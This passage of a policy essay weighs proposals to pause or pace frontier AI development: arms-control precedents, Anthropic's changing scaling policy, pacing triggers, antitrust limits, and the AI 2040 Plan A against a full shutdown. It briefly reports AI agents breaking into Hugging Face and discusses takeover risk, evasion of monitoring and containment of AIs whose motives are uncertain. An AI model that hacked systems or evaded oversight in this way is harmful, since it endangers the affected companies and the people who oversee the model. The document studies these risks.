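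The effect on binding policy is harder to find. The June withdrawal came before the Hugging Face break-in, so that incident can't explain it, though Mythos's abilities may. *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by 11 September AI company staff, American lawmakers and the European Union were calling for limits, and Trump said he had no concerns about extinction. Two days later he acknowledged a need for some regulation but worried more about giving up America's lead, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). The safety channel with China followed that month. The incidents probably helped bring it about, but Trump and Xi had other reasons to meet.

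So the warning shots mostly moved people who were already uneasy, and led to talks and statements more readily than to limits. This is disappointing for anyone who plans to wait for an accident and then propose a treaty. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, judged in mid-September that major safety laws or global cooperation were unlikely before major incidents occurred. Hundreds of AI agents had already hacked a company by then, but that incident was apparently not major enough to bring about either.

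As far as anyone knows, the break-in did no lasting harm, and an incident that killed people might have much more effect. But as AI becomes more capable, an accident large enough to persuade a reluctant president is also more likely to be one that nobody can stop. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Andrea Miotti (2026), who campaigns for a ban, wants governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". Waiting could still make sense if advocates have a text ready and the accident is large enough to persuade leaders but small enough to stop, though advocates can control only whether the text is ready.

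Earlier technologies suggest that a shock can produce an agreement quickly, but usually a narrow one. By August 1963, ten months after the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow had a hotline and, with Britain, a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. They then carried out more tests underground than they had above ground. Five months after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, governments adopted a convention that obliged them to tell each other about nuclear accidents, but they did not agree to stop building reactors.

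### How long earlier agreements lasted

MIRI's draft relies heavily on the history of arms control. Sceptics point to governments that have cheated on arms-control treaties or left them. Supporters answer that this argument would rule out every such treaty, including several that have worked.

| Agreement | In force | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | 1923–1936 | Limited battleship fleets until Japan left |
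| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 1963 to now | Ended most tests above ground and allowed those below |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1970 to now | Most countries never built nuclear weapons, but four outside it have |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1975 to now | The Soviet Union secretly broke it until about 1992 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | 1988–2019 | Destroyed 2,692 missiles before the United States left, accusing Russia of cheating |
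| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1997 to now | Members destroyed all declared stockpiles, though Syria used such weapons after joining |
| New START | 2011–2026 | Limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, then expired |

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the best case for optimism. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. The strongest reason to worry is the biological weapons treaty, which has been in force for more than fifty years but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union, one of its main sponsors, ran a huge secret weapons programme for about the first seventeen of those years.

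In this small sample, the treaties that survive required the great powers to give up relatively little. The nuclear powers kept their bombs and went on testing them, and their generals had come to see germs and gas as poor weapons. The three treaties that have ended each limited weapons that major powers still wanted, and they lasted 13, 31 and 15 years. A halt on AI would resemble those three, because it would require the United States and China to give up something that both governments think will decide their rivalry. MIRI wants a halt to last for decades if necessary, but only one of those three, the INF Treaty, lasted even three decades.

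Governments have also tried to stop an arms race near its start. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control. America would have kept its bombs until the controls were working, and the Soviet Union refused. The Soviets tested their own bomb three years later. An AI halt agreed while one country leads could raise the same suspicion that the leader wants to freeze its advantage, although MIRI's draft would bind the leader from the beginning.

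The Washington treaty is a better precedent than its short duration suggests. The United States could probably have outbuilt Britain and Japan, yet it opened the conference by offering to scrap 30 of its own large warships, finished and unfinished. Warships were very expensive and Congress was reluctant to keep paying for them. The US offer counts against Trump's claim that a country in the lead has no reason to cooperate. But algorithms would be harder to limit by treaty, because governments can't count them the way navies could count their rivals' battleships.

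Rivals have sometimes cooperated on safety without agreeing to limit what they build. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to prevent accidental nuclear detonations. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) argues that cooperation on AI could play a similar role, but warns that it carries risks of its own. Because such cooperation lets both sides keep building, it is much easier to agree to than a halt but would do much less to slow the race.

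Supporters of a halt have one good reply to the discouraging pattern in the table. Governments can control their missiles, so they sacrifice something by giving them up. But MIRI thinks nobody could control a superintelligence built with current methods, and a government that believed this would lose nothing by not building one. If two governments both believed it, a treaty between them would need inspectors mainly to catch people who didn't. The feasibility of a halt therefore depends a lot on whether leaders can be convinced that alignment is this hard, and Trump has not been convinced so far.

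Leaders can change their minds. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an evil empire in March 1983 and signed the INF Treaty in December 1987, but that took nearly five years and a new Soviet leader who wanted a deal. This precedent is encouraging if superintelligence is ten years away, but if it arrives in 2027, as the AI Futures Project forecasts, Trump would have to change his mind within months.

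## Should a pause be demanded with or without conditions?

A company could stop training more capable models without waiting for a treaty between governments, so campaigners have made demands of both. Since 2023, pessimists have argued about how to word these demands, mostly about whether to attach conditions. These conditions can cover when a pause should start, who else has to join, or what would end it.

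### Four demands

Some people want developers to stop when a danger sign appears. Companies' safety policies express this as an if-then commitment. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes a definition: "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." If the mitigations aren't ready, "we will delay AI deployment and/or development". Training continues as usual until the sign appears.

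Others ask a company to stop if its rivals also stop. In September 2025 the campaigner Michaël Trazzi went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office. He asked its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that DeepMind would halt frontier development "if all the other major AI companies agree to do so". A chief executive gives up very little by granting this request, because the company wouldn't have to halt until all the others agreed.

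The Superintelligence Statement of October 2025 calls for an immediate prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before there is" both "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

The last demand is to stop now, with no stated date or test for starting again. Connor Leahy, the head of the London AI company Conjecture, and his colleague Gabe made it in autumn 2023, when they wrote, "In a saner world, all AGI progress should have already stopped."

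A proposed pause can have a condition for starting and no set end. MIRI's draft treaty would take effect only once the United States and China had both signed it, and it has no end date.

### The six-month letter and the 2023 debate

The open letter that the Future of Life Institute organised in March 2023 specified a minimum length for the pause rather than a condition for ending it. It called on AI companies to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which no leading company did. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies wouldn't act quickly.

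That September the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a written debate on pausing among people who took the danger seriously. The organisers could not find anyone to defend a plain six-month pause, although many participants had signed the letter as a compromise between positions they liked better. Most people expected companies to spend more than six months preparing their next big training runs anyway, so the pause would have delayed nothing.

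Opponents also warned of a hardware overhang. If chips keep improving while training stops, developers can make a sudden jump when the pause ends, and sudden jumps are harder to study than gradual progress. One opponent noted that the computing power a dollar buys had doubled about every two and a half years. On that trend, the gain after t years is

2^(t/2.5)

which is about 15% after six months and sixteenfold after ten years. So the objection has little force against a short pause, unless companies stockpile chips in the meantime. It is a strong objection to a long pause that leaves chip-making alone, which is one reason MIRI's draft controls chips too.

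Some participants preferred what became known as a surgical pause. The leading developer would carry on until just before AI became dangerous, then pause and use its whole lead to work on safety. If its nearest rival were two years behind, it could stop for almost two years without falling behind. Researchers would also have much better models to experiment on than they had in 2023. But the leader would have to know how close the danger was and how far behind its rivals were, and a mistake about either could ruin the plan.

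Dario Amodei now makes a similar case about timing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. In his view, the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks an extra year or two would be very valuable with today's models.

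This is a fair point about experiments, but governments could also have used the time. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), employees of AI companies wrote that the world still "lacks the technical and governance tools" to deliberately slow the whole frontier. Building them would have been a good use of a pause in 2023, however weak the models were.

Other participants wanted a pause to last until governments had set up a regulator modeled on the US Food and Drug Administration. One of their critics feared that the pause would become permanent, as several moratoria expected to be temporary had. That risk would worry someone who expects great benefits from AI soon, but not someone who already thinks a safe superintelligence is decades away.

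### The quarrel over scaling policies

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research group GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

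Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, defended such policies that October as "pauses done right". He argued that anyone who wants a pause presumably has some condition in mind for ending it, and might as well ask companies to write that condition into their policies. Governments could later make the policies compulsory.

Paul Christiano supported scaling policies more cautiously. He thought a lasting, well-enforced worldwide pause that included hardware would reduce the risk further, but would be costly and politically very difficult. He believed good scaling policies could bring most of the benefit, and that people who doubted the danger could accept them too.

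Leahy and Gabe thought scaling policies made a real stop less likely. They complained that Amodei had used his company's policy to make a moratorium look like the extreme version of an extreme view. Christiano's organisation had described such policies as a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. When Leahy and Gabe asked politicians for a stop, they heard that most AI safety people disagreed. The two believed many of those people privately agreed with them but kept quiet to protect their influence, and called this lying.

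Commenters objected to that word. One argued that a campaigner who wants a minimum wage of $20 can honestly lobby for $15, as long as she doesn't hide her preference. Another pointed out that many of those who stayed silent might not share Leahy and Gabe's beliefs. Christiano openly said in a post at about the same time that a global pause would be safer, so the accusation doesn't fit him well.

The complaint about tactics is stronger than the accusation of dishonesty. When experts who fear extinction recommend a compromise, an official can reasonably conclude that the danger requires nothing more. Hubinger's argument also assumed that a company would keep its promise even if doing so became expensive.

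### Two tests for lifting a ban

Two years later, the Superintelligence Statement put the burden of proof on developers. Under a scaling policy, training continues until someone finds evidence of danger. The statement instead called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe, so the ban would stay in place while they were unsure.

Max Tegmark invited the heads of all the American frontier companies to sign the statement, and none did. An OpenAI employee who declined to sign objected that nobody had defined superintelligence or said how working on it differs from working on AI in general. The employee also expected a ban to push the work into secrecy. Tegmark answered that lawyers and experts could settle the wording once there was political will for a ban. Many laws come about that way, but the vagueness matters more than usual here, because a company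 can support the statement in principle and keep improving its general models when nobody has defined the point at which it would have to stop.

People also disagree about the two tests. One signatory of the 2023 extinction warning accepted the demand for scientific consensus but objected to the demand for public support, because majorities have opposed many changes that later proved good. Requiring public support makes more sense as a way to get consent than as a way to ensure safety, since the public can't judge whether an alignment method works but has to live with the result.

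Neither test has a numerical threshold. If "broad consensus" meant nine experts in ten, a fairly small group of doubters could keep the ban in place for decades. If it meant a simple majority, companies that employ many of the experts might reach it rather easily. MIRI would probably welcome the stricter threshold, but many other signatories might not.

### What Anthropic promises now

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the company's promise to pause. Under the old policy, Anthropic was to halt a model's training once the model's abilities passed a set level, unless the company was sure the model would be safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* calls this a binary trigger. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company confirmed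 it would "no longer abide by its commitment to pause" and blamed stronger competition and a lack of effective regulation.

Anthropic argues in its new policy that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes this passage alongside a remark by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The argument is serious, but Anthropic also had competitors in September 2023, when it made the promise, and in the meantime it received credit for a commitment it later judged unwise.

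Readers on LessWrong disagreed about whether the company had ever promised to pause even if its competitors did not. Some pointed out that earlier descriptions of if-then commitments had mentioned escape clauses. Another replied that it would be odd to read "we will delay" as "we will delay unless others don't". The plain wording supports that reply. A promise with an unstated exception for competition would have meant very little, because there was always going to be competition.

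Anthropic still makes a narrower promise. TIME reported in February that the company would delay development if its leaders thought both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The condition now depends on how far along rivals are as well as how dangerous the model is, and Anthropic judges both. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July and was the current version in early December, still has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors".

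Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but wanted people to hold the company to account for breaking a promise. He wants Anthropic to stop scaling up its models and campaign for a pause. In a second post, he noted that Anthropic can rewrite the new policy at any time, so outsiders mainly have to trust the company. The policy's firmest parts are regular risk reports and the requirement that senior executives, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust approve big advances. According to Anthropic's change log, a revision in April gave the Trust slightly more power by letting it request outside reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers.

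In June, Anthropic called for a way to slow or pause frontier development, but not for an immediate slowdown or pause. Amodei's essay that month, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposed compulsory testing for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, with the government able to block dangerous models, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported. This is again a proposal to stop if there are signs of danger, but here the government could enforce the stop.

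### From pausing to pacing

In their July statement, the employees asked for an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier". Anthropic and OpenAI both backed it from their official accounts within about a day. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), a Chinese report, contrasts the statement with the 2023 letter, in which people mostly from outside the leading companies asked for an actual pause. OpenAI said only that the world might have to control the speed of AI at some point. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg objected the same day, saying that centralised control was the greater danger, although Meta's chief scientist had signed the statement.

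Amodei went further in September. He wrote "We must slow the pace" and proposed three steps: giving outside evaluators employee-level access at every frontier company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and talks with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the first. The four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). But Amodei also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

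Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that the race was dangerous but doubted that the industry should police itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning and preparing to sell shares, and such a company has less to lose from a slowdown that keeps every company in its current place in the race.

On 29 September, six AI companies signed a White House accord of voluntary safety commitments, which was nearly the opposite of a demand to stop. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the accord alongside Team Human, a new campaign for an international agreement to slow AI down.

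In November, Anthropic delayed the release of its next frontier model by six weeks to work on protections against unauthorised hacking, and Amodei said the delay could grow if he was not satisfied with progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The company's shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*), so investors evidently did not expect the delay to hurt it much. Delaying a release also slows AI development less than pausing training does, because a company can use an unreleased model to help build the next one.

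On the same day, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He believes safe AI is possible, and added that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is an offer to pause alone, and it may be sincere. But the pause would happen only if the people with the most reason not to change their minds did so, and no outsider could tell when they had.

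Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed pacing development by pretraining loss, which is closer to a real trigger. Each company would adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. Kaplan welcomed the idea in December but thought loss was a poor basis for a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the paper, gives an example. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model (about 0.876 against 0.902), so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, even though o3 was more capable, scoring 149 on Anthropic's index against GPT-4.5's 137. Developers could also shift the loss figure by changing how they train or test, and a cap on loss would push them towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

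Kaplan therefore proposes tracking several things together: general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic would share the data with OpenAI and others. This would make a future limit harder to game, but the plan does not set the level at which anyone should stop. In October Anthropic had promised a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reported.

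### Would a danger sign come in time?

A trigger has to fire well before the danger arrives, because testing a model, arguing over the results and actually stopping all take time. Suppose AI becomes dangerous at level D, its ability doubles every d months, and a stop takes L months to arrange. The trigger then has to sit no higher than

T = D / 2^(L/d)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI becomes dangerous when it can finish tasks that take a person 1,000 hours, and that bringing about a stop takes six months. If the length of task AI can finish doubles every four months, the trigger has to be set at about 350 hours. If AI research speeds up and the doubling time falls to two months, the trigger has to be set at 125 hours.

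Nobody has a good way to measure that yet. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. In November METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that the abilities that matter for automating AI research were becoming harder to measure. A trigger that today's tests could detect reliably would have to be so low that the best models have already passed it. People who rely on danger signs therefore have a reason to think the time to stop may be now.

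The Hugging Face break-in was about as clear a danger sign as anyone could have specified in advance. According to *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, a LessWrong post, OpenAI's Sam Altman confirmed that the company had paused training on the models involved. So a danger sign can lead to a pause, but this pause covered only particular models at one company, and the rest of the industry kept training.

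Conditions are supposed to make promises checkable, and outside checks have improved. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well staff can oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. But when METR assessed Anthropic in autumn 2026, the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers go faster. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that material had been redacted. The public could not check most of the reasons for those conclusions.

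### If everyone waits for everyone else

A promise to stop if others do addresses the fear of losing the race, and people who would never support a unilateral pause can accept it. But if every company promises to stop once its rivals have stopped, they can all keep that promise forever without stopping. A better wording would commit each company to stop on a fixed date, provided that every named rival had signed by then, which is how treaties often work.

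Even then, one refusal is enough to block the pause. If six companies each had an independent 80% chance of signing, the chance that all six would sign would be about 26%. In practice, each would be more likely to sign after seeing others do so, but Zuckerberg's response in July suggests that at least one might refuse. A pledge could instead take effect once companies with, say, 90% of the relevant computing power had joined, if they were willing to pause without the few that hadn't.

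American companies that signed such a pledge might also be breaking the law. The Sherman Act forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and agreeing to improve products more slowly looks a lot like one. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that it had to ban competitive bidding to protect public safety. A company can decide on its own to slow down, and rivals can generally lobby together for a law that would slow them all, but a private agreement between them is much riskier.

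On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). Speeches in favour of the same policy are fairly weak evidence of an agreement, but the suit gives company lawyers a reason to discourage anything more specific.

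Amodei, who had called some kinds of coordination "legally challenging", asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Altman said safety work need not wait for one. They may both be right, because companies can share most safety research without a waiver, but an agreed limit on the speed of AI development probably needs one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

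With guidance, companies would know when the government intends to sue, but private plaintiffs such as the subscribers could still sue, so guidance might not be enough for an actual agreement to pause. A broad exemption is dangerous because companies could use it to protect their profits and call it safety. A law that set the limit itself would avoid both problems, though Congress would have to pass it.

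### Asking for a stop without conditions

One argument for an unconditional demand is that nobody can weaken it by redefining a threshold. Anthropic had a written condition for pausing for 29 months, then removed it in February. Leahy and Gabe had argued in 2023 that such policies would mainly make continued scaling look acceptable, and the removal is evidence for their view. However, no leading company or government has ever accepted a demand for an immediate stop, so the record doesn't show that asking for one works better.

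Critics say that an unconditional demand offers no first step. This is a fair complaint about a slogan or a demand addressed to one company, whose managers could only comply completely or ignore it. It is less fair to MIRI, whose demand has no end date but whose draft details the first steps, which are declarations and secure communication lines between officials.

*Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* raises a harder objection, about what happens once a pause is in place. Its writer initially supported a pause but became wary after talking to antra, a contributor to the research group Anima Labs. antra argued that people who secretly kept training would gain enormously, and that politics would make the pause "virtually impossible" to lift. Anyone who foresaw this would have more reason to cheat from the start. antra doubted that governments could restrict training for more than three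 or four years before someone broke the rules.

The estimate of three or four years is a guess, and a pause that began to fail that soon would at least not halt AI forever. But the point about incentives is a good reason to state how a pause would end, because a laboratory that expects to resume once it passes a known test has something to gain by complying. It is hard to write that test before anyone knows what a solution to alignment looks like. A demand could specify who will decide, what evidence they must publish and when they will review it, and leave the scientific standard for later.

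## Should AI be stopped for decades or advanced slowly under a treaty?

If the United States and China agreed to end the race to superintelligence, they would still have to decide how to use the time they gained. Scher and colleagues would stop AI from becoming more capable, for decades if necessary. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) would instead let AI keep improving slowly under inspection. The project doubts that an agreement would last for decades, so it wants people to solve alignment before the agreement fails.

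They call this proposal Plan A and present it as a year-by-year story that ends in 2040. The story is a recommendation, not a forecast, though they think it plausible enough to aim for. The American government makes only good decisions in it, while other governments act as the authors expect they really would, including cheating when it benefits them. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the deal.

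### How Plan A would work

Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote a small part of the scenario, explains the steps in *Introducing Plan A*.

1. In the late 2020s a series of alarming AI advances convinces the American president that nobody is in control. He proposes joint regulation to China. China has similar fears and is losing the race, so it would gain from an enforced tie.
2. The two governments take control of the chip supply and direct all new advanced chips to licensed buyers. They trace existing chips by much the same methods as in MIRI's draft, and the authors expect them to find 98.5%.
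3. Owners move these chips to licensed data centres, which the other country's auditors may inspect. Monitoring equipment shows each government what the other is running. Engineers would need another year or two to get this equipment ready.
4. After a pause of about a year, the existing companies start training again under a ceiling on capability. Both governments raise the ceiling together, and people everywhere can use the resulting models.
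5. In the mid-2030s they stop at roughly the level of the greatest human experts. Millions or even billions of these AIs then work on alignment, in data centres built to contain them, since nobody can yet be sure of their motives.
6. Around 2040, once people are very confident that the AIs are aligned, they give them the last word on matters such as launching nuclear weapons. Human leaders still make ordinary policy.

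In the story, superintelligence follows soon after the handover. Alexander says this is mainly for the narrative, and that if the AIs asked for more time, even until 2100, to be sure, people should give it to them.

Plan A is slow only compared with a race. Larsen, a co-author, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim was to spread development over perhaps a decade instead of one year. Rodriguez and Cox describe economic growth that still roughly doubles every year. Under the plan, the American government distributes the proceeds as a dividend, which rises from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035.

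Growth this fast would give both countries a strong reason to keep the deal, but it could also upset the balance between them. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the ratio of the American economy to China's would rise by 25% a year, or about ninefold in ten years. The proposal would therefore restrict AI-driven industry to zones that both countries monitor.

### Why not go slower?

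Alexander gives four reasons to finish within a few decades at most. The main one is that agreements break down. He notes that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A government could also secretly train a military AI on the 1.5% of chips that inspectors miss. By one estimate, that AI would take more than a decade to become decisive. Meanwhile, chips and algorithms would keep improving until a university laboratory could train something dangerous, at which point inspectors couldn't find every project. Finally, people would still face nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers while they waited. Alexander thinks this last reason would allow a delay of decades, but not centuries.

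These are good reasons not to wait forever, but two of them partly result from Plan A. Under Plan A, companies keep making chips and publishing research, both of which make secret projects easier. A government that stopped chip production would have more time before cheap hardware became a threat.

The alternative is Plan S, the full shutdown. One supporter's rule is to train no new AI until there is a very strong consensus that doing so is a good idea. In the version that Plan A's authors like best, training would stop for at least three to five years and then resume much more slowly than under Plan A.

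Eli Lifland, another author, thinks Plan S would be much better than anything less ambitious, but worse than Plan A. If he expected the deal to hold, he would rate the two about equally and might prefer Plan S, though he would still want superintelligence within roughly 30 to 100 years. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one author also said that Plan S might be better.

### How much political will each plan needs

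In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) had already arranged plans by how much political will they require. He later helped write *AI 2040*.

| Plan | Who acts | Time gained for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, with strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
| B | The US government | 1–3 years |
| C | The leading AI company | 2–9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company | Little, and with limited compute |
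| E | Almost nobody | None |

Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. By his figures, shifting one percentage point of probability from Plan E to Plan A would lower the risk by 0.68 percentage points. He still thought people should mainly work on improving Plans C and D. That makes sense if Plan A is unlikely to happen, and its authors think it is. Friedman writes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that they individually give it a chance of between 3% and 15%.

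Friedman complains that Plan A assumes the political change it depends on. That is a fair criticism of Plan A as a forecast, but it matters less for choosing between Plan A and Plan S, because both need the same two governments to make a deal and let inspectors in.

### Destroy the chips, or let them multiply?

One participant in the AI Futures Project discussion asked why governments with enough political will for Plan A wouldn't dismantle the chip supply chain. This would mean destroying many existing AI chips, the most advanced factories, the machines that print the chips and the equipment that makes those machines. Governments would also disperse the engineers so that much of the knowledge was lost. The participant guessed that if the deal later failed, countries would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train frontier AI again, which would give them time to negotiate another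 deal.

China's experience makes the lower end of that range believable. Another commenter pointed out that China had been trying to build the most advanced kind of chip-printing machine since about 2019. Reuters reported that a Chinese team, including former engineers from the Dutch firm ASML, completed a prototype in 2025, and that the government wanted working chips by 2028. If China meets that goal, the effort will have taken about nine years, with help from people who had built such machines before and with most of the world's other suppliers still in business.

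The costs would also be very high. The participant who proposed dismantling expected a huge stock market crash, though Plan A would probably cause one too because it begins with a pause. Governments would have to compensate chip companies and do without new advanced chips for other purposes. One Plan A author still thought this version of a shutdown was plausibly at least as good as Plan A.

A second variant, Plan A*, is less destructive. Governments would tightly restrict the supply of computing power but mostly let researchers keep looking for better algorithms. Without much computing power for experiments, they would make slower progress. The commenter who suggested the plan thought this could gain 15 to 30 years by itself in many cases.

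Plan A proposes nearly the opposite. It would have AI improve mostly through more computing power and would slow progress in algorithms, because governments can destroy chips but can't make people forget an idea. Companies would have to publish their algorithmic discoveries, though not the weights of their models, so they would have less to gain by paying for such research. Governments would put the data centres where rival governments could destroy them if the deal collapsed. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, predicted that this threat, "mutually assured compute destruction", would be one of the five things people discussed most.

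The part about algorithms seems weak. Romeo Dean, a co-author, reportedly accepted on a podcast that publication would not slow research enough and that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation. The commenter who proposed dismantling the supply chain doubted that regulators could achieve this. In the commenter's invented example, an Indian company publishes a vague account of a new training technique. American officials suspect that it makes models smarter, but by the time they have discussed it with the Indian regulator, several competitors have copied it. The officials are also busy with complaints about bias and about a data centre that harms fish. The commenter thought regulation of this kind would at most halve the speed of progress, and that factories and chips would be easier to control because officials can count them.

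More chips are also a danger if the deal fails. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* compares Plan A to a city that halts a fire at its gates and then builds huge wooden structures to study it. If AI research started to accelerate itself after a breakdown, it would have far more computing power than if the race had never stopped. This is the hardware overhang that opponents of a pause warned about in 2023, except that here the governments would build it on purpose. The threat to destroy data centres addresses this danger only if each government would carry it out during a crisis, before the other could move its AI elsewhere.

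### How long would the deal last?

Plan A's authors put the chance that the deal will dissolve or badly degrade by 2040 at about 50%. As an illustration, suppose the deal starts in 2029 and runs the same risk *r* of failing each year. Over 11 years,

(1 − r)¹¹ = 0.5, so r ≈ 6%

At that rate, the chance that it lasts *t* years is 0.5^(t/11), or about 15% for 30 years. Those are poor odds for anyone who wants to stop AI for a generation.

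The authors don't seem to think the rate is constant, though. Lifland puts the risk of decline at 35–40% in the first five years, while Friedman reports their ten-year estimate as about 48%. Together, these figures imply a risk of about 9% a year in the first five years and under 4% a year in the next five. If the lower rate continued, the deal would have about a 25% chance of lasting 30 years.

| Years | Chance of lasting at a constant 6% a year | Chance of lasting if the risk falls after five years |
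|---|---|---|
| 5 | 73% | 63% |
| 10 | 53% | 52% |
| 20 | 28% | 36% |
| 30 | 15% | 25% |

The risk might fall over time. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a commentary on the scenario, notes that AI would get better at enforcing the agreement. With reliable lie detectors, for example, officials who refused a test would have to explain why. But these tools come from the AI progress that Plan A allows, so a country under a shutdown might not get them. Lifland therefore guesses that a shutdown deal would decay faster, but he isn't confident because better AI could also destabilise relations between the two countries.

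One author said that such agreements often broke down when the team acted them out in war games. This is a reason for caution, but players can't reproduce the habits and institutions that governments build up over decades. The 50% figure also combines two rather different outcomes, complete collapse and serious impairment, to which Lifland gives roughly equal weight. A seriously impaired agreement might still slow AI down a lot.

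Dismantling the supply chain would make a long delay much more likely, because the delay would continue after the deal failed, until the industry was rebuilt. A 30-year delay in new frontier AI would then require a deal lasting only ten years if rebuilding took 20, or 20 years if rebuilding took ten. At the constant rate of failure, the chance of a 30-year delay would rise from 15% to between 28% and 53%. These figures assume that governments finish dismantling the industry before the deal fails and that nobody hides a factory.

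### Covert projects

Plan A estimates a chance of about 10% that a covert project will build AI that outdoes the top experts before 2040 without being detected. In one branch of the scenario, a secret Chinese project has computing power equal to about 500,000 H100 chips, compared with about 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. It reaches that level of AI only around 2043. One reader was baffled that the project needed more than ten years to do what the leading companies would otherwise have done in about one. An author replied that computing power is a key driver of progress and the project would have very little of it.

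That would still be enough to train some very capable models. If the chips ran at half their capacity, they would manage

500,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 = 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations a second

The covert project could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in under five days. Anthropic said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year took fewer operations than that. The project would mainly lack the computing power to do large numbers of experiments and to run many AI researchers at once. If better ideas matter more than the authors assumed, 10% is probably too low, especially since Plan A requires everyone else to publish their discoveries.

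One commenter wanted governments to restrict AI research papers for this reason, much as they restrict nuclear secrets, and to station Chinese and American officials permanently in each other's laboratories. Another replied that both governments would then know about any very efficient algorithm and could secretly use it. One of Plan A's authors also feared that censorship would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe. That matters for a plan that relies on outsiders to notice mistakes.

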